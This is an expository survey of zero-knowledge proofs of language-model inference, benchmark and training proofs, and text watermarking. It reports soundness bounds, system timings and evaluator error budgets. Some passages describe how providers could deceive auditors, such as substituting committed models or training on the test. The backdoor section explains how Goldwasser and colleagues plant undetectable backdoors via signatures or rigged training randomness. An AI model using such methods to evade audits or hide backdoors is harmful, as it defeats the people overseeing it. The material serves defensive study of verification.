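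A range check is also a lookup, in a table that lists every value in the range. In zkGPT such a table can have more than 2^32 entries, so Qu and colleagues use Lasso, a lookup method that splits large, regular tables into small ones. For m lookups in a table of n entries split into c parts, the prover commits to about 3cm + c·n^(1/c) field elements. A million lookups in a table of 2^32 entries split into four parts therefore require about 12 million elements. Many older methods need work proportional to the table's four billion entries. Division and square roots then each need only some advice from the prover and a single range check.

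When the protocol reaches the circuit's inputs, the verifier holds many claims about the weights and the advice. One more sumcheck merges them into a claim about a single point, and the prover opens its commitment there. The verifier accepts if the opening is valid and all the earlier equations held. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover can generate the whole proof without interacting with the verifier and send it as a single 101-kilobyte message.

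The proof covers the integer version of the model, which can differ slightly from the original. Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision*, avoid this difference with ZIP, a system that proves computations in standard double-precision arithmetic. They tested it on data such as handwritten digits, faces and film-review sentences, but not on a large language model.

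### Adding up the error in NanoZK

*NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) calculates an error bound for a complete inference. It proves each layer separately, so a model with 32 blocks needs 34 proofs, one for each block, one for the step that turns tokens into numbers, and one for the step that scores possible next tokens. At each boundary between layers, the provider publishes a Pedersen commitment to the activations, which are the output in one proof and the input in the next. A chain of SHA-256 hashes fixes the order of the commitments, and a Merkle tree commits to the weights.

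A cheater could attack any of these components at any of the 34 positions.

| What the cheater would have to do | Assumption that rules it out | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a false statement about one layer | Discrete logarithms are hard on the Pallas elliptic curve | 34 × 2^-128 |
| Open one boundary commitment to two different sets of activations | Discrete logarithms are hard on the same curve | 34 × 2^-128 |
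| Replace a commitment or some weights without changing the hash | SHA-256 collisions are hard to find | 34 × 2^-128 |

By the union bound, the total error is at most 102 × 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-37 (2^-121). Splitting the model into 34 parts therefore reduces security by less than seven bits. With twelve blocks, the bound is 42 × 2^-128, or about 1.2 × 10^-37, though Wang's appendix mistakenly rounds this to 3 × 10^-37 too. The layer proofs also use the Fiat–Shamir transform, so their soundness requires a hash function that behaves like a random oracle.

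Wang's theorem justifies adding up the terms, but the 2^-128 in each term is an assumption about what a feasible attacker can do. A cheater who computes 2^64 SHA-256 hashes finds a collision with probability about 2^-129, which fits the assumption. This probability grows with the square of the number of hashes, so 2^80 hashes raise it to about 2^-97. The success probability of the best general attacks on discrete logarithms grows in the same way. The figure of 3 × 10^-37 therefore applies to a cheater limited to roughly 2^64 steps, and the bound for a stronger cheater is larger but still tiny.

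The theorem also requires each circuit to describe its layer's arithmetic correctly. The error bound does not account for mistakes in the circuits, so if a programmer forgets a range check, a cheater may be able to get a false result accepted every time. The verifier must also check all 34 proofs, because the bound does not cover a layer whose proof the verifier skips.

Wang has not yet run the design at the size the bound applies to. The largest complete block Wang timed has a width of 128, compared with 768 in GPT-2, and the figures for GPT-2 are projections. NanoZK also checks matrix products one multiplication at a time, without sumcheck, so wide layers take a lot of computation.

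### Which models have researchers proved?

Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, an early system, in 2024. It took about 15 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor to prove an inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. ZKML, another 2024 system, took 67 minutes for the far smaller GPT-2.

Published times are hard to compare because they can cover different amounts of work. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. It also describes zkLLM as covering only certain components, such as softmax, although Sun and colleagues presented zkLLM as a proof of the entire inference.

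In DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues cover every token of the answer by checking the finished text. Each of the model's predictions depends only on earlier tokens, so a single pass over the prompt and answer together contains every prediction that needs checking. A circuit that repeated the whole generation process would grow with the square of the text's length, or would need a computationally heavy model of computer memory. In its *Engineering updates*, Lagrange, the company behind DeepProve, reports GPT-2 proofs for full sequences of 1,024 tokens.

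In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), Yunxiao Wang worked with a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3. For a system called ZK-DeepSeek, Wang converted all 671 billion of the model's parameters to integers, which increased the model's size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes. But Wang timed proofs only for selected components, with inputs of 24 rows. Proving one product of a 24 × 7168 matrix and a 7168 × 512 matrix took 204,138 seconds (more than two days) on a workstation.

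About 95% of that time went into proofs about the weight matrix, and Wang proposes reusing these proofs for later queries. Reuse could weaken the check, because the proofs depend on a random value that a provider would then know before choosing its output. As with Freivalds' check, the provider could then look for a false product that passes.

Two systems from the summer of 2026 divide the work into smaller pieces. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) splits a zkGPT-style proof into parts that share commitments at their boundaries, so that many processors can work at once. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs from reusable operations that can be combined for different architectures.

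In the table below, a dash marks a missing value.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Commitment scheme (hardness assumption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | GPT-2 scale | One pass; coverage disputed | 15.8 s | 126 KB | — | Hyrax (discrete logarithms) |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | One pass, giving one new token; partial according to Gailly and colleagues | 21.8 s | 101 KB | — | — |
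| ZK-DeepSeek (2025) | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | Selected components, 24 rows | 2,447–204,138 s per component | 32–36 KB per component | About 0.3 s per component | Inner-product argument (discrete logarithms) |
| ZIP (2025) | Small classifiers | Linear and nonlinear layers; no generated tokens | — | — | — | — |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2 variants | One block of width 128; full GPT-2 only projected | 94 s per block; about 14 min projected for GPT-2 | About 83 KB projected for GPT-2 | About 6 min projected for GPT-2 | Inner-product argument and SHA-256 (discrete logarithms, hash collisions) |
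| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | Whole model, all generated tokens; up to 1,024 for GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, 86 for Gemma 3 | — | 1–3.7 s | — |
| zkComposer (2026) | GPT-2 | The same pass as zkGPT, in parts | Up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT | — | — | Same as zkGPT |
| OpenLLM (2026) | Various | Whole model, built from separate operations | — | Smaller than earlier systems | Lower than earlier systems | — |

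### Where the cost comes from

Sanjaya and colleagues ran zkGPT on a machine with 192 processor cores. Running GPT-2 on 64 tokens took 94.55 milliseconds, and proving the result took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long.

Matrix multiplication is not the main obstacle, at least in systems that use sumcheck. To prove the product of an n × m and an m × k matrix, the prover does work proportional to nm + mk, while computing the product takes nmk multiplications. But each of the prover's steps takes much more computation. An ordinary processor multiplies two 16-bit integers in a single operation but needs many operations to multiply two elements of a 255-bit field. The prover must also commit to the advice, often with slow elliptic-curve arithmetic, and prove a range check for every rounding step.

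Memory is another limit. In tests by Sanjaya and colleagues, zkGPT's peak memory use rose from 240.5 gigabytes for 64 tokens to 532.4 gigabytes for 256. Its speed stopped improving beyond 16 threads because data did not reach the processors fast enough.

Newer systems have reduced each of these requirements. In zkGPT, Qu and colleagues made the prover's work on matrix products nearly ten times faster by skipping the padding zeros and exploiting the small size of the model's integers. They also merged neighbouring rounding steps to remove range checks, and rearranged the circuit so more of it could run in parallel. Overall, zkGPT is about 185 times faster than ZKML. zkComposer can work on one part at a time, which reduces peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1, or process the parts together to save time.

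Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. On one machine, it proves GPT-2's output at 174 tokens per minute, so a 500-token answer still takes almost three minutes. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute.

Proving inference remains much slower for larger models in most published work. The August 2026 review *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, by noze, cites a preprint by Xie, Lu and colleagues that reports 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, on a single processor core. At that rate, proving a thousand-token answer would take more than 41 hours.

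### Deployment in late 2026

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) assessed twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen already had some commercial basis, but none of the four vendors surveyed (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock) offered cryptographic proofs of inference. Ansari rated these proofs as requiring research and development, meaning they are roughly five to ten years from use, because proving a frontier model's output takes far too much computation. The survey put secure hardware that attests which program it ran at two to three years from use, but customers would have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

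Ansari's evidence on the vendors dates from May 2026, and several companies have made announcements since. In June, Lagrange Labs released DeepProve as open-source software and said it had generated over 12 million proofs. That total covers all AI proofs, so it does not show how many language-model answers customers have verified. The company also advertised verification in milliseconds, but Gailly and colleagues measured 1 to 3.7 seconds for language models.

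In August, a start-up called Attestable reported much higher speeds. According to noze, its system handles Gemma 4 31B, a model about 250 times the size of GPT-2, at 53 tokens per second on a single H100 graphics processor. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 mebibytes and take 157 to 648 milliseconds to verify. Attestable calls these results early, and its system still converts matrix products to integers. The company claims 100 bits of security, but as of 12 August it had not named its proof system or published the field size or a soundness analysis. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an error bound for it as they can for NanoZK.

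Anthropic, one of the four vendors in Ansari's survey, has since introduced FlashProve, a zkSNARK it developed with academic cryptographers, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026). FlashProve would let a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it, even when a routing service or an attacker could have substituted another model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could be used in consumer products and internal security, and could help verify that developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

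## What does an accepted proof tell an evaluator about the model?

Developers promote proofs of inference as a way to check AI companies' claims about their models. Evaluators such as regulators and corporate customers mostly want to know how capable and how safe a model is, but an accepted proof is evidence only that a given output came from running a specified model on a given input.

### The proved statement

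The verifier knows the architecture A, the input x, the output y and the provider's commitment to its secret weights. If it accepts the proof, it accepts this statement:

> The provider knows weights W that match the commitment, and the architecture A with weights W turns the input x into the output y.

An error bound such as 2^-121 limits only the chance that the verifier accepts a false statement. Much of what an evaluator cares about is not part of the statement being proved.

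An accepted proof ties the output to whatever weights the provider committed to, but it doesn't identify the model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) therefore describes the guarantee as relative to the commitment. A provider could advertise a model that passed last year's safety tests, commit to a different one with the same architecture, and produce valid proofs from then on. If the weights are public, the evaluator can rule this out by computing the commitment from the published file. If they are secret, the evaluator needs other evidence that the committed model is the tested one.

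The proof also applies to the integer version of the model, while providers normally serve a floating-point version, whose results can depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, consider this gap acceptable for inference but not for training. Even in inference, a small rounding difference can change a word when two candidates have nearly equal scores, and every later word may then change too. An evaluator can measure how often the two versions disagree on a sample of prompts, but this does not prove a bound on how often they disagree overall.

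The proof also doesn't show where the input came from. A customer can check that x is the prompt they sent, but someone reading a published proof can't tell whether x was a typical question or the one that made the model look best out of a thousand attempts. Randomness raises the same problem, because language models usually choose among likely words at random. Gong and colleagues assume that a public, committed seed fixes these choices. If the provider could instead pick the seed after reading the prompt, it could rerun the model until it liked the answer, then prove that run.

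Finally, the output y may be false or dangerous. If the committed model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the provider can prove that the model gave this answer, and the proof is as sound as it would be if the model had answered Canberra.

### How much computation did the provider do?

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues also pointed out that a valid proof does not show that the provider did a large model's worth of computation to get the answer. The proved statement concerns the result, however the provider reached it, so a provider could advertise a large model while answering queries with only as much computation as a much smaller one needs.

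Gong and colleagues stress that soundness is intact. The statement the verifier accepts is true, and the mistake is to read it as evidence of effort. They found this mistake in the glossaries of two cryptocurrency companies, Ledger and CoinGecko, both of which describe such proofs as including details like the model's size.

This gap matters little to an evaluator who cares only about the answers, since the committed model gives the same answers however the provider computes them. It matters more when a price or a legal threshold depends on the model's size. Gong and colleagues considered also asking providers to prove facts about the structure of their weights, but concluded that this would take a lot of computation and might still not close the gap. They suggest behavioural tests and trusted hardware as partial remedies.

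### Proving a benchmark score

Evaluators can learn little about a model's abilities from a single answer, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with an answer key. Earlier researchers had mentioned proving a model's accuracy as a possible use of their systems. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) worked out a general method in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* and demonstrated it on several kinds of model.

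The provider runs its model on every question and proves each answer. Each proof includes the same hash of the weights, so the provider can't use a different model for the hard questions. The provider can publish all the proofs and let anyone calculate the score. This reveals every answer, so outsiders can look for problems such as lower accuracy on some groups of people. But competitors can also use the answers to train a copy of the model. Alternatively, the provider can reveal only the score, with one more proof showing that all the other proofs passed their checks and that the answers were marked correctly.

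South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to generate a proof for one token of output from a language model with only 250,000 parameters. At that speed, proving 1,000 one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine. Later systems are far faster. Benchmarks that ask the model to write code are harder to cover, because proving the score without revealing the code also requires proving that the code ran correctly.

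A proved score is useful to a customer only if the provider serves the model that was tested. South and colleagues imagine a provider that makes a model safer at some cost in performance, reports the safety results, and then serves the original, which they compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They propose letting customers challenge past answers, so that the provider must prove that the model with the published hash gives the same output. If a tenth of a provider's answers could not have come from that model, 44 random challenges will catch at least one with probability about 99%. The remaining 1% chance of missing them all is sampling error, which only more challenges can reduce.

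The provider could also train the model on the benchmark itself and then serve it faithfully. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would pass every check. The provider can cheat because it knows the test in advance, which is also how a cheater can beat Freivalds' check.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same remedy: the provider commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test data. The auditor must also choose fresh data for the next model, because the provider has seen the old data. Liang and colleagues mainly prove the value of the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, but their method can also handle scores for fairness or for refusing harmful requests.

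Trusted hardware is another way to certify a benchmark run. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) describes "attestable audits", in which a secure processor runs the tests and certifies which model it tested. It also describes cryptographic proofs as too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters, but Attestable's early results for a 31-billion-parameter model challenge that judgement.

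### An error budget for 1,000 questions

Suppose a provider proves that its model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Three kinds of error could make this score misleading.

| Source of error | Size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts a false proof | Probability of about 2^-101 | Larger fields and longer hashes |
| The questions are an unlucky sample | About 3 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence | More questions |
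| The answer key is wrong | Up to one percentage point for each 1% of wrong entries | Checking the key |

The first row uses NanoZK's bound of about 2^-121 for one pass through a model with 32 blocks. If each answer has 1,000 tokens and the provider proves every token separately, the score depends on a million passes. By the union bound, their total error is at most a million times 2^-121, or about 2^-101.

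The sampling error arises because the evaluator wants to know how the model would do on all questions of this kind. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4/1000, which is 1.55 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 57% to 63%. It misses the true value about 5% of the time, and the possibility of a false proof adds only 2^-101 to that, so stronger cryptography would make no practical difference to the evaluator's uncertainty.

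The evaluator could demand the same certainty from the sample as from the proof. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sample average differs from the true average by more than a given margin. For that probability to be at most 2^-100 with 1,000 questions, the margin must be about 19 points on each side. Reducing it to three points would take about 39,000 questions. The bound applies only if the questions are drawn at random from the uses the evaluator cares about, which is not the case for most benchmarks.

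A cleverer protocol can't avoid the need for many questions. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) proves that the number of questions must grow with 1/g^2, where g is the gap between the scores the auditor wants to accept and those it wants to reject, unless the true score is close to 0% or 100%. But the auditor doesn't have to mark all the answers. If the provider marks 1,000 answers and claims a score of 60%, but the auditor's own marking would give 57%, at least 30 of the provider's marks must be false. An auditor who re-marks 100 answers at random will miss all of these with probability below 5%. Halving the gap doubles the number of answers the auditor must mark, but quadruples the number of questions. The method needs no proof of inference if the auditor can query the model directly, and it saves the most work when experts have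 to mark by hand.

Neither cryptography nor a larger sample limits the error from a faulty answer key. If 50 of the 1,000 entries are wrong, a model that scored 60% could have a real score on these questions anywhere from 55% to 65%. The provider can prove that it compared each answer with the key, or that a second AI model judged the answers, but it can't prove that the key or the judge was right.

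Questions about ethics or safety may have no agreed answer key. Couteau and colleagues allow the provider and auditor to mark answers differently, but their protocol can distinguish two scores only if the gap between them, g, is more than twice the average disagreement in marking. If the provider and auditor give opposite marks on 3% of answers and agree on the rest, the auditor can't use the protocol to separate scores less than six points apart.

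### Proving where the model came from

A provider could also try to prove how it made the committed weights. A proof of training shows that a public training procedure, run on a committed dataset, produced them. Liang and colleagues credit Garg and co-authors with the first practical protocols, published in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. A later system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

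Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task, takes far fewer steps than training from scratch. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. For each step, the proof covers the model's predictions, the calculation of how each trained number should change, and the update itself. The errors of the separate steps add up as they do in NanoZK, and security depends on the same assumptions about discrete logarithms and the random oracle.

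Proving one step with a single training example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than four seconds. At this rate, 1,000 steps on the larger model would take almost three days to prove, and real fine-tuning usually processes several examples per step.

An accepted proof can link a fine-tuned model to a committed starting model, but it does not establish the starting model's history. The proof can also be valid even if the committed dataset contains harmful or mislabelled examples.

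In zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues prove only how well a model's finished weights perform on the auditor's data. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", the proof leaves out the training steps, so the work of proving doesn't grow with the length of training. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, they calculate about 127 bits of security and estimate 41 to 59 seconds per proof by adding up separate timings of the main operations. They warn that the result is not a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

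Nobody has yet proved the training of a frontier model, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for doing so. The developer would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and intermediate results during training, while an independent device recorded traffic between the computers. An auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would prove that it had carried them out correctly, in the same floating-point arithmetic as the processors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about three years away. They list thirteen unsolved problems, and the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their network for each token.

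Checking random steps can also miss rare cheating. If a developer cheated in 100 of a million steps, checking 1,000 steps at random would miss all 100 about 90% of the time, however sound each proof was.

### Models that prove their own answers

A proof of inference shows which model gave an answer, but not that the answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, instead train a model to convince a verifier that its answer is correct. The verifier's check doesn't depend on which model gave the answer.

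Suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, along with the equation 6 = 3·30 − 1·84. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. A wrong answer can never pass this check, because any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide 3·30 − 1·84, which is 6, and so cannot exceed 6.

The verifier is sound in the usual sense, with soundness error s. Amit and colleagues add a guarantee about the model, which they call verifiability. When a question is drawn from a particular distribution, the model convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least β.

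Soundness holds for every question because a person designed the verifier and proved the bound, while verifiability is only an average because nobody can expect a trained model to succeed on every question. If the verifiability β is 95% and the soundness error s is 2^-100, the model answers about 95% of questions with an accepted proof. For the rest, the user almost always learns that the model failed to prove its answer, and can try again or use another model. If the user starts asking unusual questions, the model may fail much more often, but the chance that a wrong answer passes is still at most 2^-100.

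Together, the two guarantees imply that the model is correct with probability at least β − s, because the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most s. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model may give correct answers that it can't prove.

In *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025), Amit and colleagues analyse two training methods. A model can imitate records of successful conversations with the verifier, or it can receive a reward whenever the verifier accepts. They report that the reward method has since spread widely, in a version known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. With either method, users get the guarantee for a particular answer only if they run a sound verifier on it.

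The approach requires an exact definition of a correct answer and an efficient way to check a proof that an answer meets it. Many mathematical and programming questions satisfy these conditions, but the question of whether advice is safe does not, because nobody has an exact definition of safe advice.

### Audits that cannot succeed

Cryptographic hardness can also work against the evaluator. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, so anyone with the secret key can get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

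The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works for any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. An evaluator who found an input on which the two differ would in effect have forged a signature. If the chance of a forgery is at most 2^-128 per attempt, then testing 2^40 inputs reveals a difference with probability at most 2^-88. Here, the kind of bound that protects a verifier from a false proof protects the person who planted the backdoor from detection.

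The result covers evaluators who can query a model but not inspect it. Zero-knowledge proofs put evaluators in this position because the proofs hide the model's weights. A provider could commit to a model with such a backdoor, honestly prove every answer and benchmark score, and still keep its key.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that inspecting the weights does not always reveal tampering. Their second construction uses a training method called random Fourier features, which draws random functions and then fits a simple classifier to their outputs. The dishonest trainer follows the method exactly, on the correct data, but picks the supposedly random functions in a special way. If a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights,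 the training data and the random choices. A similar result, under a different assumption, covers neural networks with one hidden layer. Neither construction extends to training a large language model.

Undetectable backdoors limit what an audit can certify. A classifier is robust if no tiny change to an input alters its decision. An efficient test for robustness would have to pass an honest robust model and fail one with a backdoor. If no efficient test can tell the two models apart, no efficient audit can certify robustness.

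A proof of training would not expose the second construction, because the trainer did follow the procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the verifier must also control the randomness, for example by supplying it or having several independent servers generate it together. VeriLoRA's additional matrices also start from random values, and a proof that begins from committed values does not show that the trainer drew them at random. Nobody has shown that choosing those values deliberately is enough to hide a backdoor in a LoRA model.

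Removing a backdoor without finding it is also difficult. The signature-based backdoors can survive a few extra rounds of training. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the evaluator knows roughly how large the secret changes are, but a trainer who expects this defence can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only add labelled examples to the training data, some of which contain the trigger. If the model learns a rule for recognising the trigger from these examples, then the training procedure is an efficient way to learn that rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule, so an attacker limited to adding data cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

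Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when recovering the secret required solving a hard lattice problem. The result does not cover attackers who tamper with the training randomness or write directly into the weights. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and an attacker who rarely uses the backdoor may leave very few.

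## How can a watermark detector's false-positive rate be made negligible?

In the backdoor constructions, a dishonest trainer holds the secret key. With a watermark, the company running the model holds it.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one at random. To watermark the text, the company replaces the random numbers used for these picks with numbers it computes from its key. Its detector recomputes the numbers and checks whether a text fits them too well to be a coincidence.

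*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) starts with a simple scheme. A keyed function maps any text to b random-looking bits. The model generates complete responses until one maps to all zeros, and the detector flags any text that maps to all zeros. Unrelated text does so with probability 2^-b. But the model needs about 2^b drafts per response, so a false-positive rate of one in a million takes about a million drafts. To make the rate negligible with a feasible amount of computation, the watermark has to influence each token separately.

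### Undetectability, completeness and soundness

Christ, Gunn and Zamir require three properties of a watermark.

- **Undetectability:** without the key, no feasible program can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after sending it many prompts of its own choice.
- **Completeness:** the detector recognises the model's responses, except with negligible probability, as long as writing them involved enough randomness.
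- **Soundness:** for every fixed text, the probability that the detector flags it is negligible.

Undetectability also protects the quality of the model's answers. If the watermark made them worse in a way that a program could measure, that program could detect the watermark.

The probability in the definition of soundness is over the random choice of key. The text is fixed first, and the operator then draws a key independently of it. The definition would be impossible to satisfy if the text were chosen after the key, because for any key there are texts that the detector is supposed to flag. Freivalds' check likewise requires the matrix C to be fixed before the verifier draws its random vector.

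A novel published before the operator generated the key meets this condition, as does an essay by a student who has seen neither the key nor any watermarked text. The bound holds for each such text individually, however unusual its style. Detectors that look for typical features of AI writing offer no such guarantee, and Christ, Gunn and Zamir note that these detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers more often than others. The guarantee doesn't cover text that someone composed with the help of watermarked outputs, which forgers can use to attack a watermark.

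### Steering each choice with a key

The main scheme works with two possible tokens, 0 and 1. It also works for larger vocabularies, because software can write each token as a string of bits. For example, GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens needs 17 bits per token.

Suppose first that the key is a list of random numbers u₁, u₂, and so on, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the model gives the i-th bit a probability p of being 1, the software outputs 1 when uᵢ is at most p, and 0 otherwise. The output is then 1 with probability exactly p, so to anyone who doesn't know the list, a single response has the same distribution as text without a watermark.

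The detector scores each bit as ln(1/u) if the bit is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. It doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities. Here are four watermarked bits.

| Probability of 1 | Keyed number u | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 1 | 2.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0 | 2.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.97 |

The total is 5.96. With the same key, the unrelated text 0110 scores 1.16. Any fixed four-bit text scores an average of 4 over all keys.

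Let v be u when the bit is 1 and 1 − u when it is 0. If the text is unrelated to the key, v is uniform between 0 and 1 whether the bit is 0 or 1. The score ln(1/v) exceeds s exactly when v is below e^-s, which happens with probability e^-s, so the score has an exponential distribution with mean 1.

The total score S of an unrelated text with L bits is therefore a sum of L independent exponential variables. For any t between 0 and 1, the average of e^(tS) is (1 − t)^-L. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds a given value with probability at most its average divided by that value, so

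Pr[S ≥ L(1 + δ)] ≤ (1 − t)^-L · e^(−tL(1 + δ)).

The right-hand side is smallest at t = δ/(1 + δ), which gives

Pr[S ≥ L(1 + δ)] ≤ exp(−L(δ − ln(1 + δ))).

| Length L | Threshold 1.3L (δ = 0.3) | Threshold 1.5L (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 × 10^-2 | 8 × 10^-5 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^-17 | 10^-41 |

Watermarked bits score higher because the software chose them to fit u. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, every watermarked bit scores at least ln 2, or 0.69, and the average score is 1.69. A 1,000-bit text of this kind would usually pass either threshold in the table.

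### What the pseudorandom function contributes

The operator can't use the same list of random numbers twice. If it did, the same prompt would always get the same response, and users would soon notice. If it stored a new list for every response, the detector would have to try every list.

A pseudorandom function solves this problem. It is a keyed function F whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, so a short key can replace an unlimited supply of lists. For the j-th bit of a response, the software computes u as F(r, j), where r identifies the response. The model writes the opening of each response with ordinary randomness, and this opening serves as r so that the detector can find r in the text. Watermarking begins once the opening has used λ bits of randomness, where λ is the security parameter. Two responses then share an opening with probability at most 2^-λ. At λ = 128, the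 chance of any repeat among 2^40 responses is at most about 2^-49.

The detector has no record of where the opening ends, so it tests every possible endpoint, and by the union bound the total false-positive rate is at most the sum of the rates for each candidate. Christ, Gunn and Zamir use a threshold of n + λ√n for the n bits after a candidate opening, and prove a total false-positive rate of at most L · (4/5)^λ. This is enough to show that the rate is negligible, but it is much looser than the exponential bound above. If the operator instead sets each threshold so that each candidate's false-positive rate is at most 5 × 10^-17, a text with 1,000 candidates has a total rate of at most 5 × 10^-14.

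A second version of the scheme can recognise an excerpt from a response. Its detector tries about L^3 combinations of starting and ending points, which would raise the bound for 1,000 bits to 5 × 10^-8. If the error per combination were 10^-41, the total would be only 10^-32.

These calculations treat F as a truly random function. If the real F made the detector flag some fixed text noticeably more often, running the detector on that text would be a feasible way to tell F from a random function, which contradicts the assumption that F is pseudorandom. The false-positive rate is therefore at most the bound for a random function plus the best advantage any feasible test has in telling F from a random function. An advantage of 2^-128 would make no practical difference to a bound of 5 × 10^-14. The assumption is among the mildest in cryptography, because pseudorandom functions exist if one-way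 functions do.

A long enough list of truly random numbers would also provide soundness, without this assumption. But undetectability does need an assumption of this kind. Christ, Gunn and Zamir prove that someone with unlimited computing power can detect any sound watermark that appears in a noticeable share of responses, by collecting enough responses and trying every possible key.

### p-values in two earlier schemes

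Some watermark detectors can report a p-value, the probability that unrelated text would score at least as high as the text under test. An operator who flags only texts with p-values below 10^-12 has a false-positive rate of at most 10^-12. Detectors that can report p-values include those for the scheme from Scott Aaronson's watermarking project, which began in 2022, and for the scheme John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in early 2023.

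Aaronson's scheme uses the key and the previous few tokens to compute a number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It combines these numbers with the model's probabilities so that each token is still chosen with the probability the model gave it, but the chosen token tends to have a high number. If the chosen token's number is r, its score is ln(1/(1 − r)). For unrelated text this score is again exponential with mean 1, so the bound derived above still applies.

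Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model then favours green tokens, and the detector counts them. If the lists are equally long, each token of an unrelated text is green with probability 1/2.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens and always chooses between two equally likely tokens. Under Aaronson's scheme, the average score is 1.5 per token, so a typical text has a p-value of at most 10^-41. Under the green-list scheme, if the model multiplies the weight of green tokens by 7.4, about 69% of the text is green, and the p-value is at most about 10^-32. A stronger preference for green tokens would lower the p-value further but distort the text more. Even this preference is detectable, because it changes how often the model uses particular words. Aaronson's scheme avoids this as long as no two responses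 share a passage of a certain length.

A detector's false-positive rate depends on its threshold, so a low p-value for one text doesn't make the rate negligible. If the operator flags any text whose green count is four standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text, the rate is about 3 × 10^-5 however long the text is. To make it negligible, the operator must raise the threshold as the security parameter grows. These calculations also assume that the keyed numbers for different tokens are independent, an assumption that repeated phrases can violate.

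### Pseudorandom codes

In the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, changing one word in the opening changes r and so every later keyed number. If each number is computed from only the previous ℓ bits, one changed bit affects only the next ℓ numbers, but the watermark still survives only if well under 1/ℓ of the bits are changed. Making ℓ small doesn't solve this, because after about 2^(ℓ/2) responses the same sequences recur and outsiders can notice the pattern.

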